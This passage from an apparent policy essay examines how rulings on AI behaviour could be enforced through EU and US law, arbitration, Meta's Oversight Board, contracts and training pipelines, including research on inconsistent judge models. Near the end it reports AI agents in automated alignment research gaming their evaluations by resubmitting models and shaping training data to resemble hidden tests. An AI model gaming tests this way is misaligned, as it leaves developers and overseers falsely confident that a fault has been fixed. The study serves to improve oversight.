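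The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover a loss of privacy or money alone, so it excludes many of the harms that AI agents might cause. The Commission proposed a separate law to help people who sue over an AI provider's fault, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

A government can also delay the directive by failing to write it into national law on time. An individual can rely on a clear provision of a late directive against the state, but the ECJ does not let her do so directly against a private company. She would have to ask the judge to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, or sue the state for her loss. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies without national legislation, so a parliament cannot delay its bans this way.

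### The United States

American courts cannot refer questions to a body like the ECJ, and state measures on AI rely more on auditors and attorneys general, the states' chief law officers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of the developers of the most capable models. An auditor could use an interpreter's ruling as the standard for deciding whether a developer had broken a disputed rule. But an auditor can only report a failure. The attorney general would have to compel the developer to correct it, and might have other priorities or read the rule differently.

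An early version of California's SB 813 came closer to giving an outside body's judgment direct legal effect. The attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers, and a certified developer could have used the certificate as a defence when someone sued it for injury or damage. Judges would have applied the organisation's assessment in ordinary lawsuits without an official acting in each case. But the certificate would only have protected developers from claims. Organisations that compete for developers' business also have a reason to set easy conditions, and the attorney general's power to withdraw approval was meant to counter that incentive.

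As introduced, California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with a state agency and let members of the public report misconduct to it. The agency could make audits more trustworthy, but it would have no authority over how a developer's model behaves. Congress could override all these state measures with a federal law.

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The companies could agree to have their auditors apply an interpreter's rulings, but they could stop whenever they liked. A company that misled the public about its compliance might face a deception case,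 but the case would concern its statements, not its models' behaviour.

### The hypothetical ruling in a regulator's hands

Suppose that the EU legislature made the imaginary value floor on unmasking anonymous critics a banned practice under the AI Act. The interpreter has ruled that the ban covers an agent that only compiles a critic's public posts. The agent's developer also made the underlying model, so the AI Office is responsible for enforcement. The ruling would then have to get through several stages:

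1. **Guidelines.** The Commission decides whether to put the interpreter's reading into its guidelines. Officials can leave it out, or limit it to users who openly say that they want a name.
2. **Complaint.** The critic reports the agent to the AI Office, which can decide that other cases matter more. If a different company had built the agent, a national authority would be responsible, and its staff and budget would depend on that country's government.
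3. **Investigation.** The AI Office asks the developer for records and tests the agent with similar requests. Officials can drop the case if the agent refuses in the tests, even though it complied with the original request.
4. **Decision.** The Commission can order the developer to change the agent, fine it, or settle for a weaker promise. The developer's home government may press for the settlement.
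5. **Court review.** The developer asks the General Court to annul the decision. The judges interpret the ban for themselves and can reject the interpreter's reading.

Officials can stop the ruling at any of the first four stages, usually without having to say they disagree with it, so its embeddedness would be low. But a regulator has a large advantage over a court that hears a single dispute, because the Commission could order a change to every copy of the agent in the EU at once.

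### The same ruling in a private lawsuit

The critic could instead sue in a national court without needing a regulator or minister to agree. But she would first have to find out that the file existed. The company that ordered it has no reason to tell her, and she may learn of it only after someone has exposed her.

She would then have to choose whom to sue. Under the EU's data protection law she could claim compensation from the company, because posts under a pseudonym are personal data if someone can reasonably identify the writer from them. Winning would give that company a reason to be more careful but might not change the agent. The Product Liability Directive would let her sue the developer, but only if the exposure had caused a kind of harm the directive covers, such as a medically recognised psychological illness. She might also ask the judge to enforce the ban itself.

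The judge could treat the interpreter's ruling as persuasive, ignore it, or ask the ECJ whether the ban covers compiling public posts. If the critic could show that the agent had made the file, the question would concern a real dispute, as the questions about Gemini's answers did. If she only feared that an agent might make one, the ECJ would probably call the question hypothetical. If the ECJ ruled in her favour, the interpreter's reading would have full legal force, but only because the ECJ had adopted it.

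Even so, a judgment for one critic might cost the developer less than changing its agent. Like the ministries Conant describes, the developer could pay the few people who sue and leave everything else as it was. A consumer organisation could ask for an order that covered everyone, but the judge would have to word it carefully. An order to stop helping users unmask critics would repeat the rule and leave the developer to decide what the rule meant, while a ban on compiling anyone's public posts would also stop the agent from collecting a politician's speeches.

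## Contracts and company commitments as channels for rulings on AI

A developer can promise by contract to follow an AI interpreter's rulings without waiting for legislation, and one contract can cover its business in many countries. Commercial arbitration and Meta's Oversight Board both rest on this kind of advance agreement. Courts in most of the world enforce arbitrators' decisions, while the Board depends on Meta to carry out its decisions.

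### The New York Convention

In arbitration, the parties to a contract agree to let private arbitrators, whom they help to choose, settle their disputes by issuing a decision called an award. Like international judges, arbitrators have no bailiffs to enforce an award, and the loser may keep its money in a country unconnected to the dispute. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member states, solves much of this problem.

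Suppose a Korean shipyard wins $10 million from a Brazilian shipping company in an arbitration held in London. The company refuses to pay but has a bank account in Singapore. Without help from any government, the shipyard can take the award and the arbitration agreement to a Singapore court, which must normally enforce the award much as it would a local judgment.

The Singapore judge cannot refuse because she thinks the arbitrators misunderstood the facts or the law. The company has to prove one of five defects:

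- a party had no legal capacity to make the arbitration agreement, or the agreement was invalid;
- the company did not receive proper notice or could not present its case;
- the award decides matters that the agreement did not cover;
- the choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed;
- the award is not yet binding, or a court in the country where the arbitration took place has set it aside or suspended it.

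The judge can also refuse on her own initiative if her country does not allow arbitration of such disputes or if enforcement would violate its public policy. Courts in the main commercial centres usually read "public policy" narrowly, but it can include important legislation. In *Eco Swiss* (1999) the ECJ held that national courts must treat EU competition law as part of public policy.

An arbitral award has high embeddedness because ordinary courts enforce it without a minister's approval. The judge does less than in a preliminary reference, since the arbitrators decide the whole case and she only enforces the result.

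### Born's argument about enforceable decisions

Born (2012), in *A New Generation of International Adjudication*, argues that scholars who doubt the importance of international tribunals have overlooked the busiest ones. He groups commercial and investment arbitration with claims tribunals, WTO panels and national courts that hear cases against foreign states. Winners can often use these bodies' decisions to seize a state's commercial property. By Born's count, these bodies receive roughly a hundred times as many new cases a year as traditional tribunals such as the ICJ. States also accept enforceable procedures in nearly fifty treaties a year, compared with fewer than one for the ICJ's jurisdiction. Born concludes that governments do not avoid effective tribunals, and that tribunals succeed partly because their decisions are enforceable.

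The main objection is that these numbers do not isolate the effect of enforceability. Firms and investors can start many of the cases Born counts, while only states can sue at the ICJ, so the difference may come largely from who can sue. Commercial contracts also produce far more disputes than borders do. The treaty count exaggerates the contrast because most investment treaties have only two parties, and ten states would need 45 such treaties to do what one joint treaty could. WTO panels are also busy, even though winning states cannot seize the loser's assets.

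Enforcing an award against a state can also be slow. The law protects embassies, military equipment and most central bank reserves from seizure, and investors who won awards against Spain over cuts to renewable energy subsidies have spent years pursuing its property abroad. Collecting money from an AI developer should be easier, because developers have no such immunity and often have customers, offices and bank accounts in many countries. But it is much harder for a court to make a developer change how its model behaves than to make it pay.

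### The Oversight Board's rulings on single posts

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over user data and false information damaged its reputation. The Board began work in 2020. It is the closest existing case of an outside body interpreting rules that automated systems apply, because software makes a large share of Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

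A user who disagrees with Meta's decision on a post can appeal to the Oversight Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals. The Board, which has about twenty members, chooses a few cases and checks Meta's decisions against the company's rules and international human rights law. According to its *2024 Annual Report*, the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals.

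Meta's charter for its Oversight Board obliges the company to carry out a decision to remove or restore a post unless doing so could break the law. To give the Board some independence, Meta funds it through a trust. The trust's founding agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), makes it irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has paid in. People who benefit from an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who mismanages it. Courts historically refused to allow most trusts without such beneficiaries because nobody could enforce them (Business Law Today, 2019). Meta used a Delaware law that permits a trust to serve a purpose instead. The trust protects the Board's existing funds, but it doesn't give users a right to make Meta carry out the Board's decisions.

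The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta must answer these recommendations publicly within 60 days but may reject them. This division between rulings and recommendations favours Meta, because a ruling on one post usually requires little of it, while a recommendation may require new software, more staff or a different rule for billions of users.

A case from Cambodia shows the difference. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then the prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the Board, recalls that its members feared Hun Sen would expel Facebook from the country or shut down the internet. Meta removed the video anyway, but rejected the Board's recommendation to suspend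 Hun Sen's accounts for six months.

Yoshino says that Meta has always obeyed the Oversight Board's rulings on single posts. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because many of these rulings correct plain mistakes. Of the Board's 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, which it issues when Meta has reversed its own decision on a post after the Board selected the case.

### Identical posts

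The Board can ask Meta to apply a ruling to other copies of a post. Facebook promised in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) to do so as far as is "technically and operationally feasible". Meta can store a digital fingerprint of an image in a database, compare new uploads with it, and remove the matches automatically. To restore an image, Meta can delete its fingerprint and search for copies that the software removed.

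This kind of matching spreads mistakes as widely as correct decisions. In a case the Board decided in 2022, a Meta reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to such a database, and the software removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. The removals led to 215 appeals, 98 per cent of which succeeded, but Meta left the cartoon in the database until the Board took up the case. Matching also works badly when context matters. One person may share a violent image to praise an attack and another to condemn it, so under the charter Meta should look for identical content in a parallel context.

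The method would help little with most rulings on AI models. A model seldom writes the same answer twice, and a file on one anonymous critic contains different posts from a file on another. To apply a ruling to the next file, a developer would have to change how its model handles a whole class of requests. At Meta, the Board can normally only recommend such changes.

### Who counts the recommendations

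Meta had answered 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of December 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Board's most detailed count gives the status of 317 recommendations in August 2025.

| Status according to the Board | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
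| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

The Board says that Meta has implemented, is working on, or reports already following 74 per cent of its recommendations. This does not quite match the table, where the first four rows make up about 77 per cent of the total of 315. More importantly, the 74 per cent includes promises and unproven claims. Published information shows that Meta has fully implemented only 19 per cent of the 317 recommendations, and at least partly implemented 34 per cent.

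Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, 80 per cent, but it measures the share of recommendations that the company has committed to implement or to explore for feasibility. This is a different measure because it counts agreeing to study a change, which is much easier than making it.

Meta also uses its own criteria to decide when it has carried out a recommendation. In 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to see which posts were spreading. The Board recommended that Meta give former users access to a replacement within three weeks of their applications. The Board would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75 per cent had received access in time. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, but described improvements to its application process and marked the recommendation as complete. It also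 marked as complete a recommendation to make the replacement at least as good as CrowdTangle. The Board had asked for a survey in which at least 75 per cent of users said they could continue their research, but Meta didn't mention a survey in its explanation.

Some recommendations have nevertheless changed Meta's products a great deal. Yoshino believes they have had more influence than the binding rulings. After the Board criticised Meta's rules in a case about an altered video of President Biden, Meta began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024. In 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items. Legislators and other companies were also promoting such labels at the time, so it's hard to say how much of the change the Board caused.

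The Board tried to measure the effect of another recommendation, which ended Meta's near-total ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly, "martyr") for people it considered dangerous. The number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views was 19.5 per cent higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. But events in the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word.

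Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights told AFP, in a report published by Dawn, that moderation on Meta's platforms had become worse since the Board's creation. He thought effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with power over Meta's systems. His criticism is compatible with the Board's figures, because Meta can adopt many recommendations while weakening its moderation in other ways.

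### Changing the rules without the Board

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta lifted restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and women "household objects or property". Meta also stopped searching proactively for less severe violations.

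Meta made the changes without the Board's input, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The groups calling for the resignations belonged to a coalition of more than 250 campaigners and fact-checkers, who said Meta had abandoned any pretence of oversight. The Board's members stayed, and in April they called the changes hasty and made 17 recommendations.

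Meta did not have to disobey any ruling to do this. The Board's decisions bind Meta under whatever rules are in force, and Meta writes most of those rules. If the Board finds that a rule violates human rights law, it can only recommend a new one. No EU government can rewrite the EU treaties alone. If a developer could amend a value floor by itself, it could, like Meta, obey the interpreter's rulings and still avoid their effect.

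*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, describes a body that exists "at the whim of its creator" and whose decisions technically bind no one. The AFP report, however, refers to legal commitments to implement them. Both descriptions can be partly right. Meta has made formal promises, but if it refused to restore a user's post, the user would probably struggle to enforce them in court. No one has had to try, because Meta has complied.

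The Oversight Board's funding is "irrevocable" only in that Meta cannot reclaim earlier payments; it can still stop making new ones. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding and might end it after 2028. Meta had also been sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions. On 28 May the Board announced additional money to keep it running through 2028. Reuters put the sum at $13 million, whereas in 2024 Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years. The Board's members may decide each case independently, but they know that the company they judge will decide whether the Board continues.

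### Bodies that could rule on AI models

The Oversight Board decides cases about AI-generated posts but does not rule on AI developers' models. For example, its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* records that it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a sexualised AI-generated Instagram video that impersonated a woman. The ruling concerned what Meta should do with the post and did not address what the model should have refused to make.

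In July 2026 the Board published a study of AI models themselves. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the study found leading models were twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments. No developer had agreed to act on the results. The Board wants a larger role in this field, and on 1 October it addressed an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). It would also like to work for companies other than Meta, but as of the spring Meta had declined to move forward with this, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

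No comparable body appears to have binding authority over how a major developer's model answers users. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has chosen a majority of the company's directors, but it does not decide disputes about particular answers. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust innovative but point out that its agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms and shareholders can override it. They add that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism.

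*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a joint authority modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities firms. FINRA can fine or expel its members. Expulsion is a serious threat because American law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA. The AI authority's penalties would be much weaker if developers could leave it and go on selling the same products.

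Yoshino doubts that AI companies will set up a strong board until a crisis forces them to, as one forced Meta. Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation, says that other social media companies considered similar bodies but saw no need for them because their reputations had not suffered as badly. A company that sets up a board in a crisis may also promise only as much as it needs to recover.

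### A clause that someone could enforce

A developer's published specification is normally a policy statement that the developer can revise at any time. For a promise to be enforceable, the developer would have to make it to someone in a contract. The contract could divide the work as a preliminary reference does, with the AI interpreter deciding what a value floor means and arbitrators deciding whether the developer broke it. Courts could then enforce the arbitrators' award under the New York Convention.

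If an interpreter ruled in a dispute involving one developer, another developer could later object that it had no chance to argue about the rule. A court might then refuse to enforce an award based on the ruling. The interpreter could reduce this risk by letting every developer bound by the clause submit observations, as EU governments can when a national court refers a question to the EU's Court of Justice.

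The people a value floor protects are usually not parties to the developer's contracts, but many legal systems let an outsider enforce a promise made for her benefit. In England, the contract must identify her by name or as a member of a described group, such as people whose anonymity an AI agent threatens. Under investment treaties, a government offers in advance to arbitrate with any investor from the other country, and the investor accepts by starting a case. A developer could make a similar standing offer to anyone its models harm.

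Giving the right to an organisation may be more practical. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions that provided for arbitration under the New York Convention. In 2016 two international union federations brought cases against two brands for failing to get dangerous factories repaired in time. Both brands settled, one of them for 2.3 million dollars. No factory worker had to find a lawyer or prove her own loss. For AI, groups that defend press freedom or privacy could bring cases in the same way.

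Ordinary damages would be a poor remedy because they compensate for the claimant's losses, and such an organisation loses no money when an agent exposes a critic. The contract could instead let arbitrators order a change to the model, suspend a feature or award an agreed sum. Suppose following a ruling would cost the developer 2 million euros, and ignoring it would cost 5 million if someone proved the breach. With a 30 per cent chance of proof, the expected cost of ignoring the ruling is 1.5 million, so a developer that cared only about money would ignore it. With a 50 per cent chance, the expected cost is 2.5 million and the developer would comply. A right to test the model could therefore matter as much as the size of the payment. Courts in some countries also strike out or reduce agreed sums they consider excessive.

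The contract must also say what happens when the developer leaves. An arbitration clause normally outlasts the contract, but only for obligations that arose under it. Many investment treaties therefore protect existing investments for ten or twenty years after a state withdraws. Italy left one of these, the Energy Charter Treaty, in 2016, but in 2022 arbitrators still ordered it to pay the oil company Rockhopper more than 180 million euros. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators. An AI contract could similarly keep the interpreter's rulings in force for every model the developer released before leaving, for as long as it offered that model.

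### Government, cloud and customer contracts

Governments buy a great deal of AI, so they could require suppliers to accept such a clause. But a dispute between Anthropic and the American defence department shows how weak contractual limits can be when the customer is a powerful government. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. Anthropic barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

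On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from military contractors' work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case.

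An interpreter could have decided whether a particular project amounted to mass surveillance, but it could not have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which limits the contract should contain. The government could also turn to another supplier, and it probably would not have shown the classified facts to an outside body. A contractual limit on a government's use of AI therefore lasts only as long as the government accepts it or finds the supplier hard to replace.

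A government that wants the limits is much better placed to enforce them through contracts. A city could require every AI agent it buys to follow the interpreter's rulings, and could withhold payment if one did not. The clause would cover only the version sold to the city, so the developer could keep selling a less restricted one elsewhere. But if enough large buyers used the same clause, the developer might find it cheaper to maintain a single version that followed the rulings.

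Cloud companies could also enforce the interpreter's rulings, because developers rent computing power from them and many businesses reach AI models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service. A cloud company could require developers to follow the rulings and suspend any model that did not comply. It would reach far more users than one city could, and it could act within hours. But these companies also invest in developers and sell their own AI products, so they might be too lenient with a partner and too strict with a rival. For that reason, someone else should decide whether a breach has occurred.

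Developers already use customer contracts to forbid certain uses, and they can close the accounts of customers who break the rules. These terms mainly protect the developer from its customers. A bank or hospital with enough bargaining power could also get the developer to promise that its model will follow the interpreter's rulings. A hospital, for instance, has good reason to enforce a rule that keeps its patients' records private, but little reason to enforce one that protects strangers.

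### The hypothetical ruling under a contract

The ruling on unmasking anonymous critics illustrates this gap. The company that ordered the file on its critic is the developer's customer. Even if its contract promised that the agent would follow every ruling, the company would not sue over a breach that gave it the file it wanted. The critic would have a reason to sue but no contract to sue under, and she might never learn that the file existed.

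Suppose instead that the developer has made the promise to a press freedom organisation, in a contract that provides for arbitration and a right to test the agent. The organisation can gather evidence without finding the file. It sets up anonymous accounts, asks the agent to compile their posts, and keeps the results. It then starts arbitration in London. The developer argues that the posts were public, but the contract makes the interpreter's reading final, so the arbitrators only have to decide whether the agent did what the ruling forbids. They order the developer to pay an agreed sum for each month until the agent stops.

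If the developer refuses to pay, the organisation can ask a court in any member state where the developer has assets to collect the money. The developer might argue that the award violates public policy because it restricts access to public information. That argument would be weak against a narrow order about anonymous critics, but stronger if the order also stopped journalists from compiling what a named minister had said. The promise should cover the agent as a service, whichever model it runs on, because an arbitration can continue after a model has been retired.

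The arbitrators would also have to say how the developer can show that it has complied. They could order a test with 100 new requests about anonymous critics and 100 about politicians' public statements. The test might require the agent to refuse at least 95 of the requests about critics and complete at least 95 of those about politicians, so that the developer could not pass by making the agent refuse everything.

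## Training pipelines as a channel for rulings on AI

A regulator's order or an arbitral award can oblige a developer to follow an AI interpreter's ruling, but the developer's own staff still have to change the model. They do so through a training pipeline, the series of steps that turns written rules into new weights, as engineers call the numbers that make up a model. The hypothetical ruling on unmasking anonymous critics would go through six steps:

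1. Policy staff amend the specification to say that the value floor also covers agents that only compile public posts.
2. They write example requests, some that the agent should refuse and some that it should carry out.
3. The model answers the requests many times, and a judge model grades the answers against the new reading.
4. Engineers use the grades to update the weights.
5. A test team tries the new model on requests that it did not meet in training.
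6. The company releases the new version, and customers switch to it.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, is a well-known version of the third and fourth steps. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model answers harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, engineers train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, the new model produces pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits a random principle, and engineers use these choices to train it further.

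This method picks principles at random, so one new sentence would have little effect by itself. In a constitution of 50 principles, it would come up in about 2 per cent of comparisons, and most of those would involve requests unrelated to anonymous critics. The developer would therefore need examples written for the ruling.

He and colleagues liken writing the principles to legislation, judging answers to adjudication, and updating the model's weights to enforcement. In most democracies, separate institutions do these jobs, and a higher court can correct a lower one. In the training pipeline, one company does all three, and there is nothing comparable to an appeal.

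### Wording the amendment

Many legal duties are hard to write into a specification because they bind companies and do not say how a model should answer. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and had three AI models decide which ones an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response or action. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications, 68 per cent of the obligations passed this test, compared with 25 per cent in rules on financial firms' conduct. An interpreter would save the developer some guesswork by ruling on what the model must do when a request arrives.

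A rule's wording also affects how uniformly judge models apply it. He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. They had one judge model apply the rules using twelve methods borrowed from legal interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly, and picked the five rules that produced the most disagreement. Another model then rewrote these five, and the researchers tested both versions on 5,000 real chatbot conversations.

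They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the twelve readings that lead to a given verdict. Entropy is 0 when all twelve agree. With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, it is 0.41 for an eleven-to-one split and 1 for an even split. The original rules averaged between 0.27 and 0.41, and the best rewritten versions between 0.02 and 0.10.

Some of this agreement may have come from revisions that made the rules less demanding. For example, a rule to "respect everyone's privacy" and several other rights became a rule not to infringe them, and its entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096. The original rule can require a model to act, such as by warning a user, while the revised one only requires restraint. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues still accept that a rule can become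 more consistent without matching what its author intended.

A developer that disliked the ruling on critics could use the same technique against it. If its staff wrote that the agent must not compile posts for a user who asks for the writer's name, judge models would probably agree almost perfectly, and the company in the example would still get its file. An outsider could spot this by comparing the published specification with the ruling, but not if the developer put the narrower wording only in its private instructions to the judge model.

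### Precedents as training examples

The staff who write the examples also have to settle points that the ruling leaves open. Under the ruling, the model should refuse a company's request for a file on a hostile anonymous account, but not a voter's request for a minister's speeches. However, a woman who receives threats from an anonymous account may want to compile them for the police, and the staff must decide whether the person threatening her counts as a critic.

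Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public should help draft a constitution on which developers must train every advanced model used in a country. Anyone who believed that an AI system had violated it could sue in an AI Court. The court would add its decisions to a public collection of precedents, which developers would use as training examples. Abiri imagines a case about a lending system that turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. A model trained on the decision could learn to avoid similar discrimination. It could also cite the precedents it relied on, which people could then challenge as wrong or irrelevant.

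Abiri expects precedents to shape new models more than models already in use, because he thinks constant retraining is technically and economically impossible. For enforcement, he suggests fines, or protection from liability for developers that train as required, and he would have independent auditors check the results. He calls the proposal a thought experiment and assumes that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim.

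The idea relies on a similarity between judges and AI models that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) develops at length. A judge looks for patterns in earlier cases and extends them to a new one, and a model does something similar with its training data. When the patterns support more than one answer, both need principles or values to decide between them.

The comparison between training examples and precedent is weaker when a ruling goes against what the model would otherwise do, which is when an interpreter would need it most. As Caputo notes, precedent can make a judge follow a decision that she disagrees with. A single judgment from a higher court can do this even if a hundred older ones point the other way. Training examples only make some answers more likely. A thousand examples based on the ruling would compete with everything else the model had learned, including many cases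 in which gathering public information was what the user needed.

A judge can also read a precedent's reasons to see which facts mattered, but a model trained on examples may pick out the wrong ones. If every refusal in the training set contains the word "anonymous" and every permitted request names a politician, the model may learn to refuse whenever it sees that word. It might refuse to collect an anonymous eighteenth-century pamphleteer's essays for a historian. Good examples therefore come in pairs that differ only in the fact that matters. The interpreter knows why it ruled as it did, so it is well placed to write some of them. If developers had to publish the examples they wrote themselves, critics and journalists could object to any that misrepresented the ruling.

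### How consistently judge models apply a rule

In the third step, the developer's choice of judge model partly determines how the rules are interpreted. He and colleagues gave the same rules and conversations to five judge models from three model families. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two very vague rules, including one that an answer should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

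The researchers then told all five judges to use the same interpretive method on the five most disputed rules. The judges usually disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they had no method to follow. But methods that reduced disagreement on one rule did not always do so on another, so the interpreter would have to say how to read each rule.

Judge models can also contradict themselves. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six of them on 500 scenarios with 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification, repeating each request five times. Each judge assessed every scenario against each rule separately and against all the rules at once. In one scenario, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku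 5.5 flagged a violation of a rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but flagged no violations when given all 57.

Each judge gave significantly different verdicts in the two settings on between 65 and 79 per cent of the rules, and almost all of the differing verdicts were more lenient in the full set. Many of these rules concerned style, such as being concise, but some were among the most important in the specification. For example, all six judges were more lenient about a rule against pursuing goals the model had not been given.

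A judge was inconsistent if its verdict on the whole set of rules did not match its separate verdicts on each rule. This happened in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of scenarios with two rules and 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Part of the increase may come from the larger number of checks. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of separate checks, and these errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44 per cent of scenarios. Such false alarms cannot explain why verdicts on the same rule became more lenient in the full set. The experiment also has no correct answers to compare with, so the judges may have been too strict when checking rules separately or too lenient when checking them together.

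Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Requiring a verdict on every rule** before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less.
- **Training one judge** to match its overall verdicts to its separate ones cut inconsistency from 71 to 38 per cent of scenarios.
- **Rewriting the rules** to state which ones take priority made the judge consistent in about a fifth of scenarios where it had not been, and inconsistent in 4 per cent where it had been consistent.

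They did not test how inconsistent judges affect the models that developers train with them. But if a developer trained its agent with the ruling on critics as a separate rule, then tested it with a judge that read the whole specification, the agent might score better than it should even if no one cheated. The interpreter could reduce this risk by writing, say, 200 cases with its own verdicts and asking the developer to show that its judge model reached the same verdicts in nearly all of them.

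### Whether a correction carries over to new requests

The fourth step is the hardest for an outsider to follow, because she can learn almost nothing about how the model will behave from a list of changed weights. The main question is whether training on a limited number of examples changes the model's answers to requests that were not among them.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on correcting known faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) reported that an AI agent could reduce faults such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults, including deception and privacy violations, in small models with about two to seven billion weights. The agents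 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tested them, using about 30 minutes of training on one processor for each attempt.

For each fault, the agents received scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, but never saw the questions. A separate evaluator also used another benchmark that it kept secret from them. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method did better on this hidden benchmark than the untrained model. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Training on many copies of the company's request for a file would probably teach the agent little about other requests of the same kind.

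Anthropic, where some of this research took place, reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, whose score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing the results.

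In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found some 2,400 examples that raised the early version's score in simulated conversations to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. This result weakens Abiri's assumption that precedents must mostly wait for new models. Constant retraining from scratch may well be impossible, but a developer can probably train a correction into an existing model within days. It would still have to test and release the corrected model.

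A new ruling would be harder to carry out than these corrections because someone would first have to write a benchmark for it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. If a developer later trained the agent to be more thorough at research, the agent might start compiling files on critics again. The developer would therefore have to repeat the tests for every new version.

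Developers that leave the correction to an AI agent also risk being misled about whether it worked. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, none of which they reported as successful. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in some it built training data to resemble the test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, even without cheating, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving the developer wrongly confident that it has succeeded. An agent that misread the ruling could base both the training data and the test on that misreading, and the new model would pass.

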